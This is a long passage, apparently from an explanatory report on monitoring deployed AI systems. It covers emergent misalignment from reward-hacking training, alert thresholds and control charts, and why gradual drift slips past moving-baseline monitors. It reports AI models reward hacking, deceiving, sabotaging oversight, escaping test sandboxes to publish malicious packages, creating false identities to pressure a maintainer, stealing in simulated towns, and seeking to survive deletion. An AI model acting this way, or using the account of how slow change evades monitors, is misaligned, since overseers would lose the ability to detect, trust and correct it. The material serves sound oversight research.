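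Asking the model about its habit would not have helped either. Jose and Stastny also trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, so the training appeared to have worked. But once the model had learned to cheat, its scores ran from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than any run without the documents. The experiment covers only one model and one set of tasks, but it is a clear reason not to treat a model's stated attitude as evidence of how it will generalise.

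Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's design with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and got less consistent results. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but the broader misalignment appeared only some of the time and varied widely between tests. One of the worst models had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 per cent across the tests, but its rate was 65 per cent on the scenario about framing a colleague and 2.5 per cent on Betley's questions. An operator who had run only Betley's questions would have thought the model had almost no misalignment.

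Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their trials of inoculation prompting. In a discussion of the work, they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. The claim that framing limits the spread therefore rests mainly on Betley's educational version, Anthropic's study and the replication by Jose and Stastny.

The misalignment may still be there under particular conditions. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT‑4.1 trained on the educational data did become misaligned when a question contained cues from the training prompts. Inoculation prompts had a similar side effect in their experiments. A later prompt of similar form could trigger the misalignment, even if it had the opposite meaning. Using training examples that came from the model itself or included its reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

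Diluting the bad data also hid the problem. The same researchers trained GPT‑4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. In another experiment, one fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

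As with the Nerdy personality, the problem is concentrated in one segment, but this segment is much harder to find. OpenAI could break down goblin mentions by personality because there were only a few personalities, but nobody has a list of every cue that might matter. An average over all conversations will hide a problem that occurs only in conversations about fishing trips.

### Signals inside the model

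Developers can measure a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared GPT‑4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and looked for features that had become more active. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

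The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and researchers named it "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT‑4o give malicious answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer, so the feature helps cause the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also found that the feature became more active before misalignment appeared in test scores. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5 per cent bad examples. The models' misalignment scores rose above zero only at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. In a separate trial, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero on the main test, but the feature was more active, and the model showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

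Operators would like such a gauge for every new habit, but Wang and colleagues found the feature by starting from models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features without using the misalignment test, the toxic persona feature and three features linked to sarcasm were still among the 100 that had risen most, but someone would have had to pick them out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions rose in all of them, but most of the features that changed had no evident connection to alignment.

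Some later work suggests that developers could prepare the gauge in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant internal pattern before any harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model does not have.

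Internal signals might also help operators check whether a repair has worked, since behavioural tests of repairs have misled people. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT‑4o on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment almost back to zero. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of benign conversation, but could still trigger the misalignment with prompts that resembled code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a model recover after 40 examples of good financial advice and then resist further bad training, which looked like a return to a stable state. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. After they equalised the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again.

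### The missing base rate

All of this evidence is biased, and operators should take that seriously. The goblins were documented because they multiplied, and the misaligned models exist because researchers set out to make them. Many other quirks must have appeared in one version and vanished by the next, as the blissful conversations between copies of Claude did. Hardly anyone reports a word that a model overused for a month, so nobody knows what share of quirks are early signs of something worse.

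Even a good warning sign is hard to interpret unless the operator knows what share of quirks lead to something serious. Suppose an operator has seen 200 quirks, 4 of which led to something serious, and a certain sign was present in 3 of those 4 and in a tenth of the others. The sign seems excellent if the operator looks only at the serious cases, but it was also present in about 20 harmless ones, so a new quirk that shows it has only about a 13 per cent chance of being a precursor. If 40 of the 200 had been serious and the sign had appeared at the same rates, that chance would be about 65 per cent.

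The laboratory studies don't show how often a harmless habit turns out to be an early sign of something worse. Schreiber and Goldstein's figure of two models out of 12 covers only models that received deliberately harmful training, so it is weak evidence about ordinary verbal habits. Williams and colleagues come closer, because they counted the same 20 misbehaviours in about 1.3 million real conversations, whether or not anything came of them. One was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that was new in GPT‑5.1, the model in which OpenAI first measured the goblins. It persisted in GPT‑5.4 at about 35 cases per 100,000 responses, although they had forecast fewer than 2. But a list of known misbehaviours leaves out habits that nobody yet considers bad, as the goblins would have been.

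A log of all observed quirks would begin to fill the gap, provided that people made each entry before they knew how the quirk would turn out. Each entry would need the date, the model version, a definition precise enough for someone else to repeat the count, and the rate in each segment of use. People would later add what happened, even if the habit went away. With a few hundred entries, an operator could compare the quirks that grew with those that faded and see whether concentration or transfer distinguishes them.

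Staff reports alone would make a poor log, because people report what amuses or annoys them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader source. AI judges at OpenAI search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, check whether the model did something wrong, and group similar cases. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The judges also found habits that are harmless on their own, such as a model ending eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help. But this method could miss a habit that users find charming, such as mentioning goblins, because few users are upset by a single instance.

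A log would also need many entries before it could reassure anyone. Even if 100 quirks had all proved harmless, the true share of precursors could still be 3 per cent, because at that rate a run of 100 harmless quirks would occur about one time in twenty. And operators often intervene. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the data, so nobody will learn what the habit would have become in the models after GPT‑5.5. The log should therefore record each intervention and its date, and count suppressed quirks separately from those that faded by themselves.

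## How are monitoring thresholds set, and what do they miss?

A company whose system gives a million answers a day cannot read them all, so to notice new behaviour it uses software to track counts and sets alert thresholds, the values at which a person must look or act. To set a threshold, the company has to decide what to count, what figure is normal, how far the count may move before an alert goes out, and who responds.

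### Choosing what to count

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report on the workshops and related research, lists baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

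Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. Counting words is much easier than checking whether answers are true, because someone has to supply correct answers for comparison, and in live use these often arrive late or not at all. An operator can therefore have detailed data on its system's vocabulary while knowing very little about how accurate the answers are.

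A list of things to count also covers only what somebody has thought of. OpenAI counted "goblin" only because one researcher had happened to notice it. An operator can rely less on luck by comparing how often the new model version and the previous one use each word. This would find a word that the new version uses more often without anyone having to guess it, but it would miss a habit that has no typical vocabulary, such as agreeing too readily. Tracking many thousands of words instead of one also produces more false alarms.

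NIST's *Measure*, part of the guidance to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, advises organisations to document which risks they will not measure and why. That record can later help operators interpret an absence of alerts. If nobody has been measuring flattery, a year without alerts about it is no evidence that the system doesn't flatter.

### From a baseline to an alert

Shewhart's control charts, which he devised for factories, are still the standard way to turn a baseline into a threshold. The operator calculates the mean of past counts and their standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical count lies from the mean. The limits are then:

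upper limit = mean + *k* × standard deviation

lower limit = mean − *k* × standard deviation

A count outside the limits triggers an alert. The operator chooses *k*, and the usual choice is 3.

Suppose a system gives a million answers a day and a phrase appears in 2 of every 10,000, so the operator expects 200 answers a day with the phrase. If each answer has the same small chance of containing it, independently of the others, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the mean, or about 14. With *k* = 3, the limits are about 158 and 242. A rise of 175 per cent, the figure OpenAI reported for "goblin", would take the count to 550, almost 25 standard deviations above the mean. A rise that large would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but the operator would detect it this way only if someone were counting that phrase.

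A smaller operator would have more trouble. With 10,000 answers a day, it would expect only 2 with the phrase, and its upper limit would be about 6.2. After the same rise the average would be 5.5, so the chance of an alert on any given day would be only about 31 per cent, though the operator would probably get one within a week. The lower limit would be below zero, so the phrase could disappear altogether without triggering an alert.

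Real counts also vary for reasons other than chance. People ask about different things at weekends, and "goblin" presumably becomes more common around Halloween. An operator should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own daily records instead of relying on the square root. If the records give a standard deviation of 30 instead of 14, the limits widen to 110 and 290. The jump to 550 is still obvious, but a 40 per cent rise, to 280, no longer triggers an alert.

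The choice of baseline period matters at least as much. If the operator starts counting only after the rise, when the phrase already appears 550 times a day, the limits will be about 480 and 620, and the chart will show nothing unusual for as long as the habit stays at its new level. An operator that starts monitoring a new measure should therefore run the same count on saved answers from earlier versions where possible.

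### The cost of false alarms

If a measure follows a normal distribution, it will fall more than three standard deviations from its mean about 0.27 per cent of the time by chance alone. That is about one false alarm a year for a single measure checked daily, and about 2.7 a day for 1,000 measures. A larger *k* reduces false alarms, but only bigger changes then trigger an alert. The last column below uses the phrase that appears 200 times a day, with a standard deviation of 14.

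| *k* | False alarms from 1,000 measures | Rise needed to reach the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 46 a day | 14 per cent |
| 3 | about 2.7 a day | 21 per cent |
| 4 | about one every 16 days | 28 per cent |
| 5 | about one every five years | 35 per cent |

Setting *k* to 5 has little downside for a phrase this common, because the operator can probably tolerate missing a rise of 30 per cent. The downside is much greater for rarer behaviours.

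These rates are calculated as if the operator knew the true mean and standard deviation, but in practice it estimates both from a limited record. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) gives a formula for the false-alarm rate that accounts for this. The difference is small with a baseline of 200 readings, but with ten the formula gives a rate of about 1.9 per cent at *k* = 3, so 1,000 measures would produce about 19 false alarms a day instead of 2.7. An operator that has just installed a new model version has this problem, since it has only a few days of data when it most needs to detect changes.

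If 1,000 measures produce 81 false alarms in a month with one real change, staff will have to investigate 82 alerts to find it, and they may well stop investigating carefully. One remedy is to alert them only when a measure is beyond the same limit two days running. If the days are independent, this reduces false alarms from 1,000 measures to about one every nine months, but it delays alerts about real changes by a day. That delay would be acceptable for a verbal habit but not for an agent that is deleting files.

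An alert also needs someone to receive it. NIST says in its framework that organisations should decide who is responsible for ongoing monitoring and how often to review it. Its guidance suggests planning how to respond to an alert, such as by asking a person to review what the system has done or warning users that it is operating outside the conditions in which it is known to work. Rao and colleagues at NIST also heard from a participant who found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. A useful plan for the invented phrase might require a named analyst to check for an explanation by the next working day at 242, and the head of the team to decide whether to halt the release of the new version at 400.

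### Fixed and moving baselines

An operator can compare today's figure with a fixed baseline or with a moving one based on the last few weeks. Helm and colleagues tested both on a simulated group of AI agents.

In one experiment, five agents running on GPT‑4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each had the answers to some of 50 questions in memory. An agent could learn the other answers only by asking the others. Forty questions had permanent answers. The answers to the other ten changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. Agents that kept the first answer they learned fell to about 20 per cent accuracy on those ten questions, no better than guessing. Agents that replaced old answers with new ones did much better, but their behaviour never settled.

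The researchers asked every agent the questions at regular intervals and measured how much the answers differed between agents and from one step to another. They combined these measurements into a single number for the state of the whole group and plotted it on control charts. When they fixed the baseline early in the simulation, the number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only adapting to a changing world. When they recalculated the baseline at every step from the previous 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within its limits.

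They then made one agent start giving a planted phrase instead of real answers. When it switched abruptly, the moving baseline produced clear alarms. When it switched gradually, the limits moved with the group, and the monitored number stayed mostly within them. Meanwhile, the other agents' accuracy slowly declined and did not recover.

To see how reliable this was, Helm and colleagues ran 100 repetitions with no planted phrase, 100 with a fast change and 100 with a slow one. Running a language model that often would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple function that imitated how the agents look up and repeat answers. Its results resembled the real model's in a direct comparison. The slow change set off fewer alarms than the fast one at *k* = 2, 3 and 5, and at 5 its alarm rate was almost the same as with no planted phrase.

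The invented phrase shows why this happens. Suppose its daily count grows by one every day from 200, and the operator compares each day with the average of the previous 30. That average always trails the current count by about 15, roughly one standard deviation, so the few scattered alerts look like false alarms. After a year the count is 565, higher than the 550 that would have been obvious as a sudden jump. With a baseline fixed at 200, the expected count would have passed the upper limit in about six weeks.

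Helm and colleagues proved part of this mathematically. Under their assumptions, once a lasting change in level has filled the whole baseline period, a chart with a moving baseline triggers alarms no more often than it did before the change. They also proved that a change in the group, up to some maximum size, can raise the alarm rate by an arbitrarily small amount if it is gradual enough, because spreading the change over a longer time leaves less of it in any one baseline period. For a fixed baseline, they proved the opposite weakness, which is that any legitimate change larger than the limits allow will almost certainly set off an alarm.

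The researchers also make a broader conjecture that no monitoring method could both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. Their proofs rest on assumptions that real systems don't fully meet. One is that readings in normal operation are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this was not true in their simulation.

The theorem is about an agent that someone has set to change slowly. No one controls how fast an emergent habit grows, so it may well grow fast enough to trigger an alarm. But if it grows slowly, a moving baseline will absorb it in the same way.

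Richard and colleagues, however, cite a study in which monitors with moving baselines detected four types of problem faster than fixed thresholds did. At least two of the four, sudden losses of trust and spikes in cost, are abrupt by definition, so the result doesn't contradict Helm's.

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") is a statistical method for finding small, persistent changes. It adds each day's excess over the baseline, minus a small allowance, to a running total and triggers an alert when the total gets too large. A count that is slightly high every day for a month can trigger an alert even if it is never high enough on any single day. According to Helm and colleagues, however, CUSUM still misses a slow enough change if the baseline moves, and it triggers false alerts for legitimate changes if the baseline is fixed. They suggest running it alongside an ordinary control chart, since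 one may catch a change that the other misses.

An operator can also use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow changes. When a count passes the fixed limits, a person has to decide whether the change is legitimate, because the chart shows only its size. If it is, the operator can set a new fixed baseline and record who approved it and why. If the operator uses only a moving baseline, it updates every day to include slow changes that nobody has reviewed.

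### When nothing has happened yet

Control charts work poorly for very rare events. If an operator expects one case every ten days, the upper limit at *k* = 3 is just over one a day, so a single case doesn't trigger an alert. For a serious event, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, the sensible threshold is one case.

When monitoring finds no events, operators can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could still be. If an event has probability *p* in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. An operator that has seen no events in 300 sessions can therefore say, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.

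If an operator sees no events in 300 sessions, the rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 events a day in a system with a million daily sessions. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million sessions without an event, and a reliable way to detect one. If the detector finds only half of the events, 300 clean sessions provide about as much evidence as 150 would with a perfect detector, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 2 per cent. Similar sessions also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. For example, 300 conversations about bank charges reveal little about what the assistant would say to someone in debt.

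*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet from what was meant to be a closed test and gained access to other organisations' systems. A random check of 300 runs would have missed all six about 99 times out of 100, so a few hundred clean sessions are weak evidence that events this rare don't happen. The six runs don't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because a misconfigured test environment was part of the cause.

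### Warning signs before a tipping point

Some systems change gradually until they reach a tipping point, where a slight further change in conditions moves them into a different state. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes signs that may appear beforehand, drawing on research into ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. The central idea is that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and each day's value becomes more like the previous day's.

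A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let a measure's distance from its normal level be *x*. Each day a fraction *a* of yesterday's distance remains, and a random shock with standard deviation *s* is added:

*x* tomorrow = *a* × *x* today + shock

If the pattern of fluctuations has settled down, the variance *V* (the square of the standard deviation) is the same every day. The remaining part of yesterday's distance contributes *a*²*V* and the shock contributes *s*², so *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives:

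*V* = *s*² / (1 − *a*²)

When *a* is 0.5, a disturbance halves in a day and the variance is 1.33*s*². When *a* is 0.9, halving takes about a week and the variance is 5.3*s*². At 0.99, it takes about ten weeks and the variance is 50*s*². The daily shocks are the same size in all three cases, but typical fluctuations are about six times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5.

An operator looking for this pattern would have to plot the variance itself, because on an ordinary control chart with a moving baseline, larger fluctuations widen the limits and make alerts less likely. Variance can also rise for simpler reasons that the operator would need to rule out, such as larger shocks after a wider range of customers starts using the system. A rise in the similarity between successive days is better evidence, since it indicates a change in *a* rather than *s*. But when disturbances take ten weeks to halve,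 measuring that similarity well takes years of daily records, and developers now replace models within months.

An abrupt model update comes without these warning signs, which appear when a system approaches its tipping point gradually and spends time nearby, where recovery is slow. Installing a new version replaces the weights in a single step. The old version does not change before then, so its metrics can stay steady through its last day. To learn about the new version, the operator has to test it or release it to a small share of users first.

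The signs can also fail to appear when conditions do change gradually. In the earlier example of a database that can handle 300 queries a second and retries each failed query once, the system becomes vulnerable to collapse when demand passes 150 queries a second. Suppose it has a backlog of 100 queries, too small for any query to time out. The database clears this backlog in about 0.6 seconds when demand is 140, and in about 0.7 seconds when demand is 160. Recovery time barely changes as demand passes 150 because it depends only on spare capacity when the backlog is small. Retries affect recovery only when a backlog is large enough to cause timeouts. Recovery from small backlogs doesn't slow much until demand approaches 300, long after the system has become vulnerable.

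### Single actions and whole sequences

All the measures so far count single events, so they don't capture the order of an agent's steps or how the steps combine. Suppose a bank's agent opens a customer's file, compresses it and emails it to a stranger. This is a data leak, but the agent opens files, compresses them and sends attachments hundreds of times a day for good reasons, so all three counts stay within their limits.

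One of Anthropic's six runs followed a similar pattern. According to IST, Claude Mythos 5 was solving a security exercise when it found instructions telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist. To publish a package under that name, the model needed an account, which required an email address, so it got one from a free provider. Registering for an email address and uploading a package are ordinary steps in programming, but in this run they put malicious software on 15 real computers.

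Richard and colleagues argue that an agent should be judged on its whole sequence of steps, including its use of tools and memory. Grading only the final answer misses steps taken in the wrong order and irreversible side effects. But an operator cannot set a threshold for every sequence. An agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million possible sequences of five tool calls, and most of them will never occur twice.

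An operator can write rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as requiring an approval before a payment. Software can check these rules however the agent phrases its messages, and the operator can plot a single count of violations on a control chart. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, so the rules can easily miss emergent behaviour.

Operators can also have a second language model read and judge each sequence. This can detect problems nobody has written a rule for, but the judge's own errors become part of the measurement. Richard and colleagues report that in the first test of such judges against expert ratings, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the judge's instructions changed its verdicts even when the meaning stayed the same. In another experiment, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the rate at which judges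 wrongly approved its work rose by up to 90 per cent.

Operators can miss a change even when the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, of which 5 are harmful, and the judge detects 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 104 sessions a day, only 4 of them harmful. The upper limit at *k* = 3 will be about 135. If the number of harmful sessions quadruples to 20, the daily total rises only to about 116, well within the limit. To detect the increase, people would have to check the flagged sessions and chart the confirmed cases separately.

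A baseline for sequences also needs repeated runs, since an agent can take a different route each time. Richard and colleagues recommend running the same task many times with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording how much the sequences vary. They warn that an average success rate can hide severe instability. For example, an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of all runs might succeed every time on nine tasks and never on the tenth. The operator should therefore set limits for each type of task as well as for all tasks combined.

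### What published lists ask operators to track

NIST and the Institute for Security and Technology have both published lists of things to monitor. NIST's guidance, which covers AI systems in general, suggests comparing a deployed system's performance with its pre-release results, checking for anomalies with methods such as control limits, and setting alerts for when the figures differ. For safety, it also suggests tracking statistics such as incident response times, downtime and injuries. One item in NIST's framework, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.1* reproduces, covers "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks".

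NIST's advice on monitoring systems in use gives no value for *k* and no maximum rate for any behaviour. It tells organisations to define acceptable limits themselves and suggests questions for them to answer, including how much drift from the baseline is acceptable. This is reasonable for guidance that applies to both film recommendations and medical devices, but it means two companies can follow the guidance and set very different thresholds for the same behaviour. NIST is revising the framework.

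The list in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is narrower and concerns more serious behaviour. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and it names seven indicators that people might be losing control of an AI system:

- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend
- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
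- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but not its current situation
- drift in the model or its behaviour

The institute combines these with warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment, or three or more indicators in a single case, which is the only numerical criterion in these definitions. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

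In August 2026, the institute placed several incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Anthropic's six runs, at Level 2. It reasoned that they had affected real systems and shared one indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. But in one incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent created false identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. IST matched this case to deception and manipulation as well as unauthorised acquisition of resources. The case belongs at Level 4 if meeting any one of that level's conditions is enough. If all of them must be met, Level 2 is easier to defend, since the UK institute found no evidence of resulting harm. It is unclear from the published definitions which reading is right.

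Whether a behaviour counts as "isolated" or "widespread" also depends on how much the system is used and how hard people look. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will produce ten incidents a day in a system with a million daily sessions, and perhaps one a year in a system with 300 daily sessions. Anthropic found its cases by searching more than 141,000 runs, and would have had none to report if it had not searched. An operator that wants to use these levels as alert thresholds would have to add the number of confirmed cases, the number of sessions examined, and the share of real cases its search is likely to find.

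The best-known thresholds in AI developers' published safety frameworks are for capability, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can test for that before release by asking the model to try. Such a test doesn't measure how often a model will do something nobody asked for. That requires counting occurrences over a known number of sessions in conditions close to real use.

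## Does a stable behaviour stay stable when conditions change?

A judgement that a behaviour is stable applies only to the conditions in which the behaviour was observed. Operators should therefore reassess it when the system's model version, instructions, tools or memory change, when its tasks become longer or shorter, when different people use it, or when the number or kind of other agents it interacts with changes.

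New users can change the overall rate of a behaviour even when the system treats each kind of user as before. Suppose the bank's assistant opens 3 per cent of its answers to personal customers with an apology, and 12 per cent of its answers to businesses. If businesses send one message in ten, the overall rate is 3.9 per cent, within the bank's recorded range of 3 to 5 per cent. If more businesses sign up and they come to send half the messages, the rate rises to 7.5 per cent. The bank's range for the overall rate is then out of date, although its judgement about each group still holds.

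### Changes that no version number records

An agent's memory can put its test results out of date. Richard and colleagues give the example of a military system that keeps a picture of the situation up to date while officers hand over from one watch to the next. The system passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which, so the new officer cannot tell how reliable the picture is. The version number has not changed since testers approved the system, so nothing prompts them to test it again. Freezing the memory in its tested state would keep the test results valid, but the officers would lose the up-to-date picture they need.

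Tools and skills change even more easily. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, and anyone with access can rewrite it in minutes. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) proposes a way to score how each rewrite shifts the agent's behaviour. The paper validates the method for one trait, the tendency to seek out data, on 63 public skills from a single repository. It only begins to work out how to combine the scores into an estimate for a whole agent, which is what an operator would need.

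Adding a second model can change how a system behaves even if neither model changes. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when an attacker used them separately. By combining the two, the attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The setting was adversarial, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary teams of agents, but the experiment is a clear case where testing models separately failed to predict the result of combining them.

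### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tests how other agents affect an agent's behaviour over a long period. Emergence AI, a start-up, built a simulated town for AI agents and ran five copies of it for 15 days, each with ten agents. In four of the towns, a single model controlled all ten agents, with a different model in each town. The fifth town had a mixture of the four models. All five towns had the same roles, starting resources, tools and rules. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the tools let agents steal, punch and burn down buildings. Agents had to earn energy by acting. The simulation removed any agent that ran out of energy or that the others voted to remove.

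Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's announcement of the study in May 2026, gives the totals for successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all gone in about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all gone within 7 days) |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

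The totals are approximate at best. For the mixed town, the reported total is 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The company ran each set-up "several times", without saying how many, and reports that the general outcome was the same each time. Its figures come from one run per town. It used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It promotes an alternative to relying on a model's training, and its announcement concludes that autonomous systems need formally verified software around the model, meaning software mathematically proven to enforce certain limits. The company did not compare simulated towns with and without such software, so the simulation can't directly support that conclusion.

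The finding that attracted most attention was that Claude agents, which had committed no crimes among themselves, adopted "intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. According to the paper's breakdown, the two Claude agents in that town took 8,168 actions between them, and only three were crimes. One agent committed all three, two thefts and one act of violence. The count does not include intimidation. If exactly one of the study's twelve Claude agents was going to break the rules regardless of which agents it lived with, there was a one-in-six chance that it would be in the mixed town. The result is worth following up, but one agent in one run is poor evidence that living with other models makes Claude agents more likely to break rules.

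Unlike crime, detected lying by Claude agents was lower in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' messages, plans and diaries for deception, then checked each suspected case against the simulation's records. The Claude town had 18 confirmed cases, the most of any town. In nearly all of them, an agent asked for credits, claiming to have none left, while still holding some. At that rate per agent, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced three or four cases. The search found none, though it may have missed some. An operator would therefore have concluded that Claude agents behave worse in mixed company if they monitored only crimes, but better if they monitored only lies.

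The stronger evidence that neighbours matter comes from Grok. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the rate in their own town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority". Elsewhere in the paper, however, they commend the Claude pair for doing constructive work despite a "high-violation majority" among the same ten agents. Retaliation could be a simpler explanation. If Grok agents tend to hit back, one punch could start a long series of attacks in a town full of them, but not among agents that don't hit back. The company has released its logs, so other researchers could check how often attackers had been attacked first.

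Agents running the same model among the same neighbours also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed more than 100 crimes each, while the third committed three. An operator that tested only the third would have badly misjudged the other two.

The mixed town also shows that a count can level off even if the behaviour hasn't stabilised. Its crime count rose steeply and then flattened. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint, but according to the announcement, the count flattened when seven of the ten agents died. An operator that plots a total should therefore also plot how many agents are producing it.

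Emergence AI claims that agent societies collapse suddenly at tipping points, perhaps too fast for people to monitor and intervene. Its results are mixed. Crimes in the Gemini town rose almost in a straight line over the full 15 days, which would have given an operator plenty of time to intervene. Emergence AI also claims, more hopefully, that each town's outcome could be seen within the first week. But two of the five towns had no agents left by then, so their outcomes were already settled.

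### Disturbing the towns on purpose

In September 2026 the company released a second study, which came closer to testing whether behaviour recovers after a disturbance. Barkley (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, that the company ran seven identical worlds with different models for 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Some agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to remove another agent. Some developed a language that human observers struggled to follow, and some looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed people might end the experiment.

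These are serious behaviours, but Barkley gives no rates and does not say how many times the company ran each world. The report doesn't compare the disturbed worlds with undisturbed ones, even though agents had behaved destructively in May without any such attack. To measure recovery, researchers would need to run each world several times with a shock and several times without, and record whether the two sets of figures matched again after the shock ended.

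### A pattern that survived

Some collective behaviour persists through very large changes. Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit but only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed its first eight months, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

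The way attention to posts faded hardly changed. A ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The researchers also measured how long posts from the 15th of each month, February to August, stayed active, and all seven groups followed nearly the same curve.

Studies of human users on Twitter had found a similar decline, so the pattern may depend more on how such sites present posts than on who writes them. If so, it would probably persist if the model changed but might not if the feed were redesigned. An operator that knows what a behaviour in its own system depends on can tell which changes should prompt it to reassess whether that behaviour is stable.

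Other patterns on Moltbook were less durable. At launch, the number of comments per post followed a power law, in which a few posts attract enormous discussions, but over the full eight months a curve with fewer extremes fitted better. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents during the first month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of each community and enforced those norms on others. The change in comment patterns is a reason for caution about these findings, since the much smaller population that remained after the launch rush may have behaved differently.

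It is also unclear how much of this behaviour the agents produce on their own. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, and that the site could not verify that an agent was acting without human direction. Some apparent norms could be instructions that one person gave to dozens of accounts.

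### Agents that were meant to work alone

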